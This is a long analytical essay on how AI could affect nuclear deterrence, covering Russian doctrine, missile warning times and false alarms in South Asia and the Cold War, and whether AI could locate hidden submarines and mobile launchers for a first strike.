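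The Russian word usually translated as "deterrence" is *sderzhivanie*, which is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence mostly means threatening to respond if the other side acts. The Russian concept includes acting beforehand to restrain an opponent, with conventional weapons and information campaigns as well as nuclear threats. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy calls for keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Russian military thinkers have a related idea, reflexive control, in which a state shapes what an opponent sees so that the opponent's own reasoning leads it to choose what the state wants.

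Suppose that Russia moves missiles during a crisis to deter NATO. A Western system trained on examples in which such movements preceded attacks would report that an attack was being prepared, even though nothing had malfunctioned. Zatsepina concentrates on this kind of case, which she calls inadvertent escalation, where one side acts deliberately and the other mistakes the action for a step towards war. Her argument is therefore separate from worries about software that breaks or gives opaque errors, and better engineering alone would not solve the problem. The argument also applies to South Asia, where Pakistan might move short-range nuclear missiles as a warning to stop an Indian advance, and Indian software could classify the movement as preparation to fire.

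Zatsepina bases the argument on a close reading of Russian doctrine, leaders' statements and scholarship. She makes no claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making, but she does cite evidence of interest. In 2021, experts from a Russian defence ministry research centre wrote that decisions on using strategic nuclear forces should have AI support, with officials keeping the final say.

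She also considers whether AI could help, by analysing a rival's actions more accurately, training leaders in simulated crises or checking compliance with treaties. She concludes that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, all of which are scarce. Her argument is convincing for treaties but not for training, because a government can put its own leaders through a simulated crisis without its rival's cooperation. It could use the exercise to teach them how Russian deterrence differs from their own.

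Her argument is hard to use as evidence that AI creates new dilemmas, mainly because she describes AI systems as "amplifiers of strategic assumptions" and calls the resulting competition the classic security dilemma. Western analysts have a long record of assuming that Russians think as they do, and computers did not cause that habit. By her own account, then, AI increases the effect of an existing misunderstanding.

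She may be understating her case. An analyst who misunderstands Russian doctrine has colleagues who may disagree and a superior who can ask why the analyst expects an attack. When an AI system picks up the same misunderstanding from training data, the error may not be written down anywhere, and every office that uses the system gets it at once. The old remedy was for experts to study the rival's doctrine and for governments to discuss it. This still works on people, but now someone also has to notice the error in the software and use what the experts have learned to correct it. The remedy is therefore harder to apply, though still useful. Of the changes described here, this is the hardest to classify as a change of scale or of mechanism.

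### Dangers that nobody has listed

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, predicts in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that the next 15 years will be more dangerous whatever policies the United States or anyone else adopts. This claim is too broad to check by examining one protection at a time. He gives three structural reasons for it. AI is linking together new military technologies such as cyber weapons, drones and space systems. Nuclear weapons have returned to the centre of international competition, among smaller powers as well as the largest. And economic change has given many more countries access to advanced technology. Strategists understand the dangers of the Cold War, he writes, but those of the present age "will have to be discovered along the way".

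His main example is tracking things that survive by moving, including submarines, leaders and many missiles. He compares it with the phone apps that American car insurers offer in return for a discount. The app collects location and speed, and the insurer learns the customer's habits well enough to tell from the driving alone whether the customer or a teenage son is at the wheel. AI tracking could likewise use patterns of behaviour as well as images. A crew can hide a missile launcher under a net, but its routines are harder to hide, and moving the launcher for safety creates more data about them. The comparison does not show whether this works against real nuclear forces. If it does, moving to avoid attack would also help an enemy find them.

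Bracken also thinks rivalry based on innovation is less predictable than older forms of competition. Nobody knows at first how well a new system will perform, and no lead lasts long because others copy it or find a counter. During the Cold War, each side could at least count the other's missiles. But a government that has to guess how good its rival's software is now and will be next year has a much less stable basis for judging whether its own deterrent is safe.

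A prediction of unknown dangers is hard to test. Every new scare would seem to confirm it, and a quiet decade would not refute it, because the dangers could still lie ahead. Bracken had already made a version of this claim in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020), which found that mobile missiles had special implications for managing crises and that researchers had not studied most of them. The study did name one consequence, a familiar kind of arms race in which states would build more nuclear weapons to make up for better tracking.

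Other scholars doubt that AI will change so much. Harvard Kennedy School's *False Portents* (2025) announced a seminar whose speaker planned to argue that expectations that AI will transform strategic bargaining are largely unwarranted. Long's *History, Strategy, and Technology* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. The Cold War is still a major source of evidence about nuclear rivalry, and historians are still learning from newly declassified records why it went as it did. If the old dangers are only partly understood, Bracken's contrast between known and unknown dangers is too sharp. Some of the problems strategists discover may be old ones they had missed.

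History does offer Bracken some support. Wohlstetter had to explain in 1958, thirteen years after Hiroshima, that a deterrent force might not survive to retaliate. Two years later Schelling complained that analysts had left accidental war to novelists. He thought *Red Alert*, a paperback thriller about an American general who tries to start a nuclear war, dealt more thoughtfully with how a war might begin than any non-fiction available. Strategists were slow to understand the missile age and might well be slow to understand the age of AI, which is a good reason to look for new dangers but does not show that they exist.

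Bracken's claim would be more useful if it named a danger precisely enough to be checked. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, which Nazir and Imtiaz wrote for the US Irregular Warfare Center, describes one such danger, "synthetic foresight". Military planners might run a crisis through an AI war game ten times and find that the software picks a pre-emptive strike as the best move in six of the runs. They then carry that number into their assessment of a real crisis, although the runs are products of the software and contain no evidence about the actual rival. Soviet leaders had a similar experience with VRYAN, so the mechanism may not be new, but AI can produce thousands of detailed and plausible simulated wars in an afternoon. Researchers could measure the effect by asking planners to estimate the risk of attack before and after watching these simulations.

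## Warning time and false alarms

A leader's estimate of the risk of attack matters most in the minutes after an alarm, when a mistake is hardest to correct. Khan expects AI to shorten those minutes in South Asia, perhaps leaving commanders only seconds to verify a threat. Horowitz and colleagues think that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time because it processes information quickly. Both could be right, since Khan is writing mostly about drones and air defences in a conventional fight. Alternatively, AI might barely change the time available but make leaders readier to act within it, which could matter more than the time itself.

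### Flight times between India and Pakistan

AI cannot lengthen a ballistic missile's flight time, which limits the time available for warning and response. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculates flight times for five routes.

| Launch site | Target | Distance (km) | Flight time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargodha, Pakistan | New Delhi | 581 | 8 |
| Agra, India | Lahore | 608 | 8 |
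| Agra, India | Karachi | 1,128 | 10 |
| Sargodha, Pakistan | Mumbai | 1,470 | 11 |
| Near Karachi, Pakistan | Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 | 13 |

At these ranges, a missile on the path that needs the least speed coasts for roughly √(2*d*/*g*) seconds, where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From Sargodha to New Delhi, it would coast for just under six minutes, and the powered climb and re-entry would add about a minute each. Because the coasting time grows with the square root of the distance, a shorter route reduces warning time by a smaller proportion than it reduces distance. The route is about 7 percent as long as the path of an American or Soviet intercontinental missile, but the flight takes about a quarter as long.

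An attacker can cut the time further by firing a longer-range missile on a low, flat path. The three physicists simulated a missile with a range of about 1,100 kilometres, similar to Pakistan's Ghauri, and found that it could cover 611 kilometres in 312 seconds. It would climb to only 54 kilometres, compared with 250 when fired for maximum range. A missile would therefore take roughly five to eight minutes to reach a target about 600 kilometres away.

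Some writers give much shorter times. An article from CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, puts India and Pakistan "less than three minutes" apart. That is true of some weapons over short distances. *A Global Missile Launch Surveillance System for Strategic Stability*, a set of slides on detecting launches from space, lists 176 seconds for Pakistan's short-range Abdali to travel 95 kilometres and 267 seconds for the Ghaznavi to travel 269 kilometres. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives two to five minutes for India's supersonic BrahMos cruise missile to reach "Pakistani territory", which begins at the border, and ten to fifteen minutes for Pakistan's slower cruise missiles to reach India.

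Estimated flight times to the capitals are longer. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, gives about seven minutes for a Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and just under six for India's Pralay to reach Islamabad. Even the missile that India fired into Pakistan by accident in 2022 flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds after Pakistani radar picked it up, according to The Hindu's *Supersonic projectile from India entered our airspace*. Three minutes is a fair figure for a battlefield missile aimed near the border, but not for a strike on New Delhi from a base like Sargodha. Faster software might help when there are eight minutes to respond, but nobody can do much in three.

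### Where the minutes go

Suppose Pakistan fires a missile at New Delhi from Sargodha, and India's leaders want to send a launch order before it lands. Indian policy is to retaliate after an attack, so this example tests only what would be possible.

Mian and colleagues estimate that India would probably not detect a missile until 87 seconds after launch, when it reaches a height of about 30 kilometres. Their estimate assumes an Israeli-made Green Pine radar, a type India had bought, at Ambala air base. The curve of the Earth hides the launch, and the radar cannot search too close to the horizon without picking up clutter from the ground. After detection, operators need about 20 seconds of tracking to be sure that the missile is coming towards India and is not on a test flight, so the warning takes about 110 seconds at best.

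Someone then has to decide whether to believe the warning. In the analyst Bruce Blair's reconstruction of US practice, which Mian and colleagues use, the commander at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, has three minutes to assess a warning. Sending launch orders takes about two more. The illustrative time budget below uses those figures, allows a minute to reach the leaders, and assumes that AI could cut the assessment to 30 seconds. It also assumes that radar detection takes equally long on both flight paths.

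| Step (seconds) | Low path, staff only | Low path, with AI | Ordinary path, staff only | Ordinary path, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Assess the warning | 180 | 30 | 180 | 30 |
| Reach the leaders | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Send launch orders | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Flight time | 300 | 300 | 480 | 480 |
| **Left to decide** | **none (170 short)** | **none (20 short)** | **10** | **160** |

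AI saves two and a half minutes in both cases. On the ordinary path, this leaves leaders 2 minutes and 40 seconds instead of ten seconds, which is almost the three minutes that Russian procedures reportedly allow. But the attacker chooses the path, and on the low path the saving isn't enough, because even an instant assessment would leave leaders only ten seconds.

Better sensors could give earlier warning of a launch. The head of Digantara, an Indian space company, argued in The Week's *Seconds matter* (2026) that detecting a launch from orbit within seconds would give a country "a clear window to assess intent". Digantara has an interest in saying so. An infrared satellite detects heat, so it cannot reveal intent, and it cannot detect a missile's exhaust through cloud. Mian and colleagues expected satellites to gain only half a minute to a minute over radar. For a missile on the low path,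 a full extra minute of warning combined with AI would leave leaders 40 seconds.

The physicists concluded in 2003 that any response to a warning would have to be "predetermined and automatic". Faster assessment weakens this conclusion slightly for slower attacks, but not for the fastest ones.

The same saving matters less for the United States and Russia because they have more time. In Blair's reconstruction, an American president has about ten minutes to decide, and saving two and a half minutes on the assessment would make that twelve and a half. But distance does not provide this extra time when a submarine launches a missile from nearby. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, William Odom, a White House military aide, recalls a false report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, which made him wonder how to use "the remaining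 four or five minutes".

### How far to believe an alarm

Warning time is useful only if leaders know how far they can trust the alarm. An example shows why that is hard. Suppose a seemingly accurate warning system examines a million suspicious events, of which one in 10,000 is a real attack. It detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1 percent of the other events.

Real attacks are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a warning system assesses a million events, of which 100 are real attacks. It detects 99 of the attacks but also raises an alarm for about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless events. Leaders therefore get about 1,100 alarms, of which about 9 percent are real.

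If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, to 100, while true alarms stay at 99, about half of all alarms are true. This system is clearly better, but it may also be more dangerous.

Suppose the leaders would launch only if they thought an attack was at least 25 percent likely. With the old system, alarms are right only 9 percent of the time, so the leaders ignore them all and never start a war by mistake. With the new system, they act on every alarm and launch 100 times by mistake. Another tenfold improvement cuts the mistaken launches to ten, and alarms are then right 91 percent of the time. The danger is greatest when the system is good enough for people to act on but still often wrong.

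Leaders would not do this arithmetic in two minutes. They would more likely hear that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and wrongly conclude that an alarm is 99 percent certain to be right. They would also have their own estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raises that estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the original system's alarm becomes about 91 percent likely to be right. The estimate is a political judgement that no sensor can supply, and if it is wrong, the probability calculated from it will be wrong too.

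Engineers have always had to make a related trade-off. Lowering the threshold at which a radar reports an echo catches more missiles but also more noise. Mian and colleagues give a typical setting at which a radar detects 90 percent of targets and mistakes electronic noise for a target about once in ten million chances. That false-alarm rate doesn't include birds, odd weather or the rising moon, all of which return real echoes. AI may be better than a fixed threshold at telling these echoes from missiles, which is much of the case for using it in early warning.

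### What stopped the alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Test software simulating an attack had got into the live display. The United States sent up ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

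*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos prepared for President Carter, reported that officers noticed discrepancies in the warning within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Duty officers conferred and declared the warning false in less than six minutes. They could do this because other headquarters received data directly from the sensors, bypassing the faulty computer display.

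Low tension between the superpowers may also have helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says this made officers sceptical from the start. The National Security Archive, however, describes relations as already difficult, and cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that the same alarm during a serious crisis or a Soviet missile test could have gone much worse.

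*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the high tension of September 1983, when the United States was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe and NATO was organising a military exercise. On the night of the 26th, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker when a satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. In a TIME interview reposted by the AI Incident Database, Petrov recalled that the satellites had given the warning "with the highest degree of certainty". He put the odds of a real attack at 50–50 and told his commanders the alarm was false.

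According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Stanislav Petrov judged the warning false because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radars found nothing when the missiles should have come into range. "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

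Petrov didn't control any missiles, though popular accounts sometimes credit him alone with preventing nuclear war. Under the Russian procedure that Mian and colleagues describe, radar had to support a satellite warning before the general staff activated its links to the nuclear forces. If a similar rule applied in 1983, an alarm he passed on would probably have stopped higher up the chain of command. His judgement about the five missiles was sensible but could have been wrong, since a small surprise attack on command centres might look much the same.

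Independent evidence was decisive in 1979 and important in 1983. If two sensors had the error rates of the original example and their mistakes were independent, both would raise a false alarm at the same time for about one event in a million, and both would still detect 98 of the 100 attacks. A joint alarm would be right about 99 percent of the time. Adding a second sensor would do far more good than making the first one ten times better.

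That calculation depends mainly on the sensors being independent. An AI system that merges satellite and radar data could perform the 1979 check in seconds. But if every screen shows only the merged result, a fault in the merging software will look like agreement between sensors. Mian and colleagues made a similar point before anyone proposed using modern AI for this. They warned that two warning systems analysed together could fail together, and that the second could give leaders a false sense of security.

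*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that officers also need to be able to question the result, which is hard when they cannot tell how the system reached it. In 1980, a fault in a NORAD computer replaced zeros in routine messages with twos, so they reported 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. An officer could find the discrepancy by comparing the messages with the sensor data, but would have less to compare if a system gave only an unexplained score, such as 97 percent.

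The safest arrangement would keep the old data feeds running alongside the AI, with people who know how to read them. Even then, checking a warning can take longer than a missile's flight. In 1980, NORAD took eight minutes to establish that one warning was false, although its procedure allowed three. A missile from Sargodha, in Pakistan, would reach New Delhi within those eight minutes.

### Learning to recognise something that has never happened

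Software that learns from examples needs many cases of whatever it is supposed to recognise. There are many false alarms to learn from, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack. From 1977 to 1984, American systems produced an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year, according to figures that Mian and colleagues cite, and about 5 percent needed further analysis. All of these roughly 20,000 warnings were false, so a program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every time, even though it could never detect a real attack.

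Such records could still help test a new system. If it raised no alarm for any of 20,000 harmless events, analysts could be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.015 percent. This assumes that future events resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for faults like the 1980 computer failure. The records cannot be used to estimate how many real attacks the system would miss.

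Developers can train AI on test flights, space launches and conventional missile attacks, which provide plenty of real data on how missiles appear on satellite and radar sensors. The AI could become very good at deciding whether something is a missile, but it would have no real examples from which to learn whether a missile was the start of a nuclear war. Developers would have to simulate nuclear attacks, so the system would learn what its designers imagined an attack would look like.

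The 1979 false alarm illustrates the problem because the attack was simulated. An AI trained on similar simulations might have identified it as a real attack with great confidence. The contrary evidence came from outside the simulation, from sensors that were detecting nothing.

### Neighbours and distant rivals

The best argument for using AI in early warning is that most warnings are false and someone has to rule them out. Software can compare a suspicious signal with thousands of earlier sunlight reflections, flocks of birds and satellite faults while checking every other sensor, and it doesn't get tired. If it rules out a false alarm before the alarm reaches a head of state, the leader has one less chance to make a terrible mistake. It can also confirm a real attack sooner, which leaves more time to consult.

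Good sensors can also reassure a government that hears a rumour of an attack or loses contact with a base. The memos on the 1979 alarm praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

Better warning does not necessarily make deterrence safer, because what leaders plan to do with a warning matters at least as much as its quality. For the same reason, worse warning is not necessarily more dangerous. Russia's early-warning network lost much of its capability after the Cold War, but Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concluded in 2002 that this was very unlikely to increase the risk of an error. The network could still detect a massive attack, and its decline would not change command procedures in a dangerous way.

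On that test, AI looks more helpful between the United States and Russia than between India and Pakistan. The United States and Russia already keep forces ready to launch on warning, and they usually have time to check whether a warning is real. If they use AI to remove false alarms and keep independent sensors, they reduce the existing danger of launching by mistake. The effect on China is less certain. Better warning could make China more confident, but could also move it further towards launching on warning.

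India and Pakistan normally store warheads apart from missiles, which keeps a false alarm from leading to an immediate launch. A warning system gives their armed forces a reason to change that, since a few minutes of notice are little use if the missiles take hours to prepare. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana expected organisations that acquired early warning to lean towards launch on warning. In *When early warning is no warning* (2004), they proposed that both countries agree not to build such systems. They also noted that firing interceptors at a false target could be dangerous, because the other side might mistake the interceptors for an attack.

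AI makes the worry about short warning times stronger. No sensible planner would rely on having ten seconds to decide, but if AI extended that to two minutes and 40 seconds, it might look usable. A planner who built a launch-on-warning policy around that figure would have used up all the time AI had saved, and would still have no answer to a missile on a low path.

Neighbouring states could use AI more safely by connecting it to shelters, hotlines and investigators, but not to their nuclear forces. Khan suggests "pause-and-verify" rules that would require a second confirmation before automated air defences expanded their targets during an unclear alert. The same idea could work for nuclear warning, but only for a government whose forces can survive an attack.

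Most of this supports the view that AI amplifies old problems, because it changes the warning time and the number of false alarms while the old protections still work. The exception is software that merges sensor data so completely that nobody can check one sensor against another. Such software would remove the protection that mattered most in 1979 while appearing to improve it.

Governments could get better evidence by running new software on the records of old alarms. They could measure how many it rejects and how quickly, and check whether its mistakes coincide with those of the other sensors. They could also give officers and officials the same alarm in exercises, with and without AI, and see whether they spend the extra minutes checking or simply decide sooner. There may be time to do this before the systems are widely used, since Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability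 in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. In South Asia, the argument that better warning is stabilising will look much stronger if India or Pakistan installs it and leaves its warheads in storage than if it starts keeping them ready to fire.

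## Whether AI can find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

A government can safely wait out a doubtful alarm only if its weapons would survive a real attack. To make sure that some would, the larger nuclear powers have relied on submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which are very hard to find. If AI made them easy to find, it would remove the old protection that the amplification view depends on most.

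### Three ways to stop retaliation

In a 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could defeat a rival's second strike. It could destroy the rival's entire arsenal, which strategists call a "splendid" first strike. It could disable the rival's command and control, so that surviving forces never get an order to fire. Or it could shoot down whatever the rival launched.

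An attacker would probably combine strikes on launchers with missile interceptors and cyberattacks. Interceptors could shoot down missiles from the few launchers the strikes missed, and a cyberattack that delayed the order to retaliate by an hour would give the attacker another hour to search.

AI's effect on command and control is the hardest of the three to judge. Some command bunkers are hard to destroy rather than hard to find, because they lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is a more plausible way to attack command and control than bombing. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is good at finding flaws in software. He doubts that such a model could take over a warning system, but thinks it could delay or confuse one.

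An attacker could not rehearse a cyberattack on a nuclear command network. Testing malware on the real one could reveal the plan, and a rival who discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a war. Even cutting the link between the leadership and its nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists.

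### Searching the sea and the roads

Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar hardly works under water and navies mostly listen for submarines instead. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it while shipping noise masks much of what remains. Nuclear submarines are also so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another.

AI could help find submarines by combining several kinds of weak evidence. Sonar might pick up a faint hum, a magnetic detector might register the disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite might detect the trace of a wake on the surface. Pimpale also expects satellites with lasers to detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would give only glimpses and that underwater drones would have to track the submarines.

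Today's drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. Sensors in a rival's home waters are vulnerable to sabotage, and a navy can create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Submarines have not always been safe at sea, though. For parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every missile submarine the Soviet Union deployed, according to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. AI could make submarines vulnerable again for a time, even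 if it doesn't make them permanently easy to find.

Mobile launchers look easier for AI to find. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already produce more data than analysts can examine, and China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them to train a model to recognize them. Bracken includes hacked phones among the sources that AI can now combine to track moving targets.

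Finding a mobile missile launcher once is much easier than keeping track of it. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and no sensor sees it for 20 minutes, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time unseen, so halving that time to ten minutes reduces the area to about 310 square kilometres. More frequent satellite passes therefore help the attacker a great deal, and AI can narrow the search further by excluding places where a heavy truck cannot go.

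In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated tracking mobile launchers with radar satellites. He found that it would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures, some already available, could defeat the system. Defenders can string netting over roads, drive in short bursts under cloud, or build decoy launchers.

Decoys have worked before. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and its aircrews believed they had destroyed about 80. They had probably destroyed none, and had most likely hit decoys and vehicles such as fuel trucks instead (Clary and Narang 2019, *India's Counterforce Temptations*). A modern classifier might well tell a fuel truck from a launcher, but a better decoy could still fool it, and commanders relying on it would be as sure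 of success as those aircrews were.

### Why destroying nearly everything is not enough

Suppose an attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all *n* launchers is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 36 percent for 20 launchers and about 0.6 percent for 100. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all of them, the attacker needs a success rate per launcher of about 99.5 percent against 20 launchers and about 99.9 percent against 100.

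Small regional arsenals are therefore more exposed even if their launchers are as hard to find as a larger country's. Their launchers are usually easier to find, because a smaller country has fewer roads and bases and its rival can devote every sensor to the search. Lieber and Press expect technology to widen the gap between strong nuclear states, which can still protect their forces, and weak ones, which will struggle to.

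The calculation assumes independence, which fails when a single AI method finds all the targets. Suppose the method has a 90 percent chance of working as intended, in which case the attack destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. The other 10 percent of the time, it has a hidden flaw, such as being fooled by one type of decoy, and the probability falls to 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but the results are very different.

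| | 20 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying all, independent errors | 36% | 0.6% |
| Chance of destroying all, one shared method | 74% | 33% |
| Average number of survivors if the shared method is flawed | 8 | 41 |

Sharing a method makes complete success far more likely, but it also creates a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The attacker cannot learn beforehand which it will get, because nobody can practise on a rival's real arsenal. Nobody knows whether the chance of a flaw is 10 percent or 40 percent, either. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe a report that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with certainty.

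*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must value victory for a first strike to be worthwhile. That value must exceed (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*)/π, where π is the chance of complete success, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of mounting the attack. Leaving out *I*, victory must be worth about 1.8 times the damage if the chance of success is 36 percent, as with 20 launchers, and nearly 170 times the damage if it is 0.6 percent, as with 100. With the shared method, these figures fall to about 0.4 for 20 launchers and 2 for 100, so a leader who trusted the method would find a first strike much more tempting.

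This formula treats all failures alike, whether one missile survives or 41. Strategists disagree about whether it should. Many academics hold that losing even a few cities would be so terrible that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's large arsenal achieves nothing. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that reasoning, AI could make a first strike more attractive well before it made a splendid first strike possible.

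### Cheaper weapons and better deception

Lieber and Press argue that nuclear forces have been getting harder to protect for decades. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90 percent, because submarines could determine their own position more accurately and missiles had better guidance. They think improved sensors are now making concealment less effective too.

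The evidence of vulnerability is much firmer for silos than for forces that can move. A silo's vulnerability depends mostly on the accuracy of the attacking missile, whereas the value of a better sensor depends on how the other side responds. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable. Lieber and Press themselves still expect the most powerful states to be able to protect their forces. AI is only one of the technologies they list, and navigation and guidance contributed more than AI to the gain in accuracy.

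Pimpale thinks AI matters mainly because it could make everything else an attacker needs cheaper. He lists six things an attacker has to do: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, intercept what is left, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He thinks these have been out of reach more because of expense than physics. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

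His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping a weapon with the cost of adding one. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. AI would reverse that advantage if it cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million. A country with a large lead in AI could then fill space with interceptors and satellites faster than its rival could add missiles.

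Pimpale's own figures support a weaker conclusion. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold saving, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. In the accounts he cites from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and overheads make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would still be roughly 30 to 50 percent of today's level. The remaining savings would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale gives some reason to expect them, since a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Equal costs would still hurt the side with the smaller budget, which until now could count on missiles being cheaper than interceptors.

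The rival must also lack comparable AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead would be decisive, partly because a determined state could steal the leader's models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most capable people at all mental work.

AI could improve missile defence by predicting trajectories and telling warheads from decoys. But the software needs examples of enemy decoys to learn from, and a state that knew others were watching could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt that data. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop other means of delivery, such as Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo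 or a bomb smuggled into a port.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Lalwani cites, argues that AI can help a defender hide its weapons as much as it can help an attacker find them. A defender could use AI to design decoys that fool classifiers, or to schedule launcher movements so that they form no pattern. The defender also has the easier task, because it needs to hide only a few weapons and can do so effectively with simple materials such as nets and plywood. Even if an attacker found every real launcher, it would still have to be sure that it had not been deceived.

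Countries that hide their nuclear forces may be slow to respond, however. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI sped up research enough, an adversary might find a weakness in the submarine before anyone could design a replacement. Mobile launchers could adapt faster because netting and decoys take only weeks, although submarines are already harder to find.

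All this favours the hider for now, at least among rich states. But hiding is also dangerous, because launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and commanders who expect to lose contact with the capital may want authority to fire on their own.

### Pakistan, India and China

Pakistan is the most worrying case of the three. According to Clary and Narang, India's best imaging satellites in 2003 could make out objects about six metres across. By 2018, India had at least six satellites that could resolve a metre or less, along with drones able to circle over most of Pakistan. A single drone with the right radar could watch a storage site and follow each launcher that left. All of this predates current AI, which would mainly help India examine more of the images.

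Clary and Narang still thought India could locate a large fraction of Pakistan's long-range weapons, but not all of them. If India destroyed 90 percent, perhaps five missiles would remain, normally enough to deter any reasonable Indian leader. They worried that missile defence might intercept those five.

The example implies about 50 missiles. If India destroyed each one with probability 0.95, it would have about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. A defence that stopped 80 percent of missiles would be of little use against all 50, since ten would get through. After the first strike, though, only two or three would be left on average, and the chance that none reached India would rise to about 60 percent, which still leaves about a 40 percent risk of losing at least one city.

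Overconfidence in missile defence could make a first strike look much safer than it is. India's defence research agency has claimed a 99.8 percent success rate for its layered defence, which Clary and Narang find hard to believe. A leader who believed it would put the chance of escaping unharmed at 99.5 percent. The Nautilus Institute's *The Role of Missile Defense in North East Asia* similarly warns that leaders in Korea who overrate their defences might provoke missile attacks that the defences cannot stop. South Korea plans to hit North Korean missiles before launch, and the paper expects the North to keep attack options with a high chance of success.

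Pakistan has cheap ways to respond. If it mixed 50 real launchers with 150 convincing decoys, India would face 200 targets, more than its estimated 190 warheads, and attacking them all would leave none to deter China. Conventional missiles could destroy some of the targets, but only if they arrived before the launchers moved. Clary and Narang add that Pakistan could scatter its aircraft over dozens of airfields, in which case India might need nearly 100 warheads for the aircraft alone. Pakistan has also dug tunnels, which India might have to attack even if they were empty.

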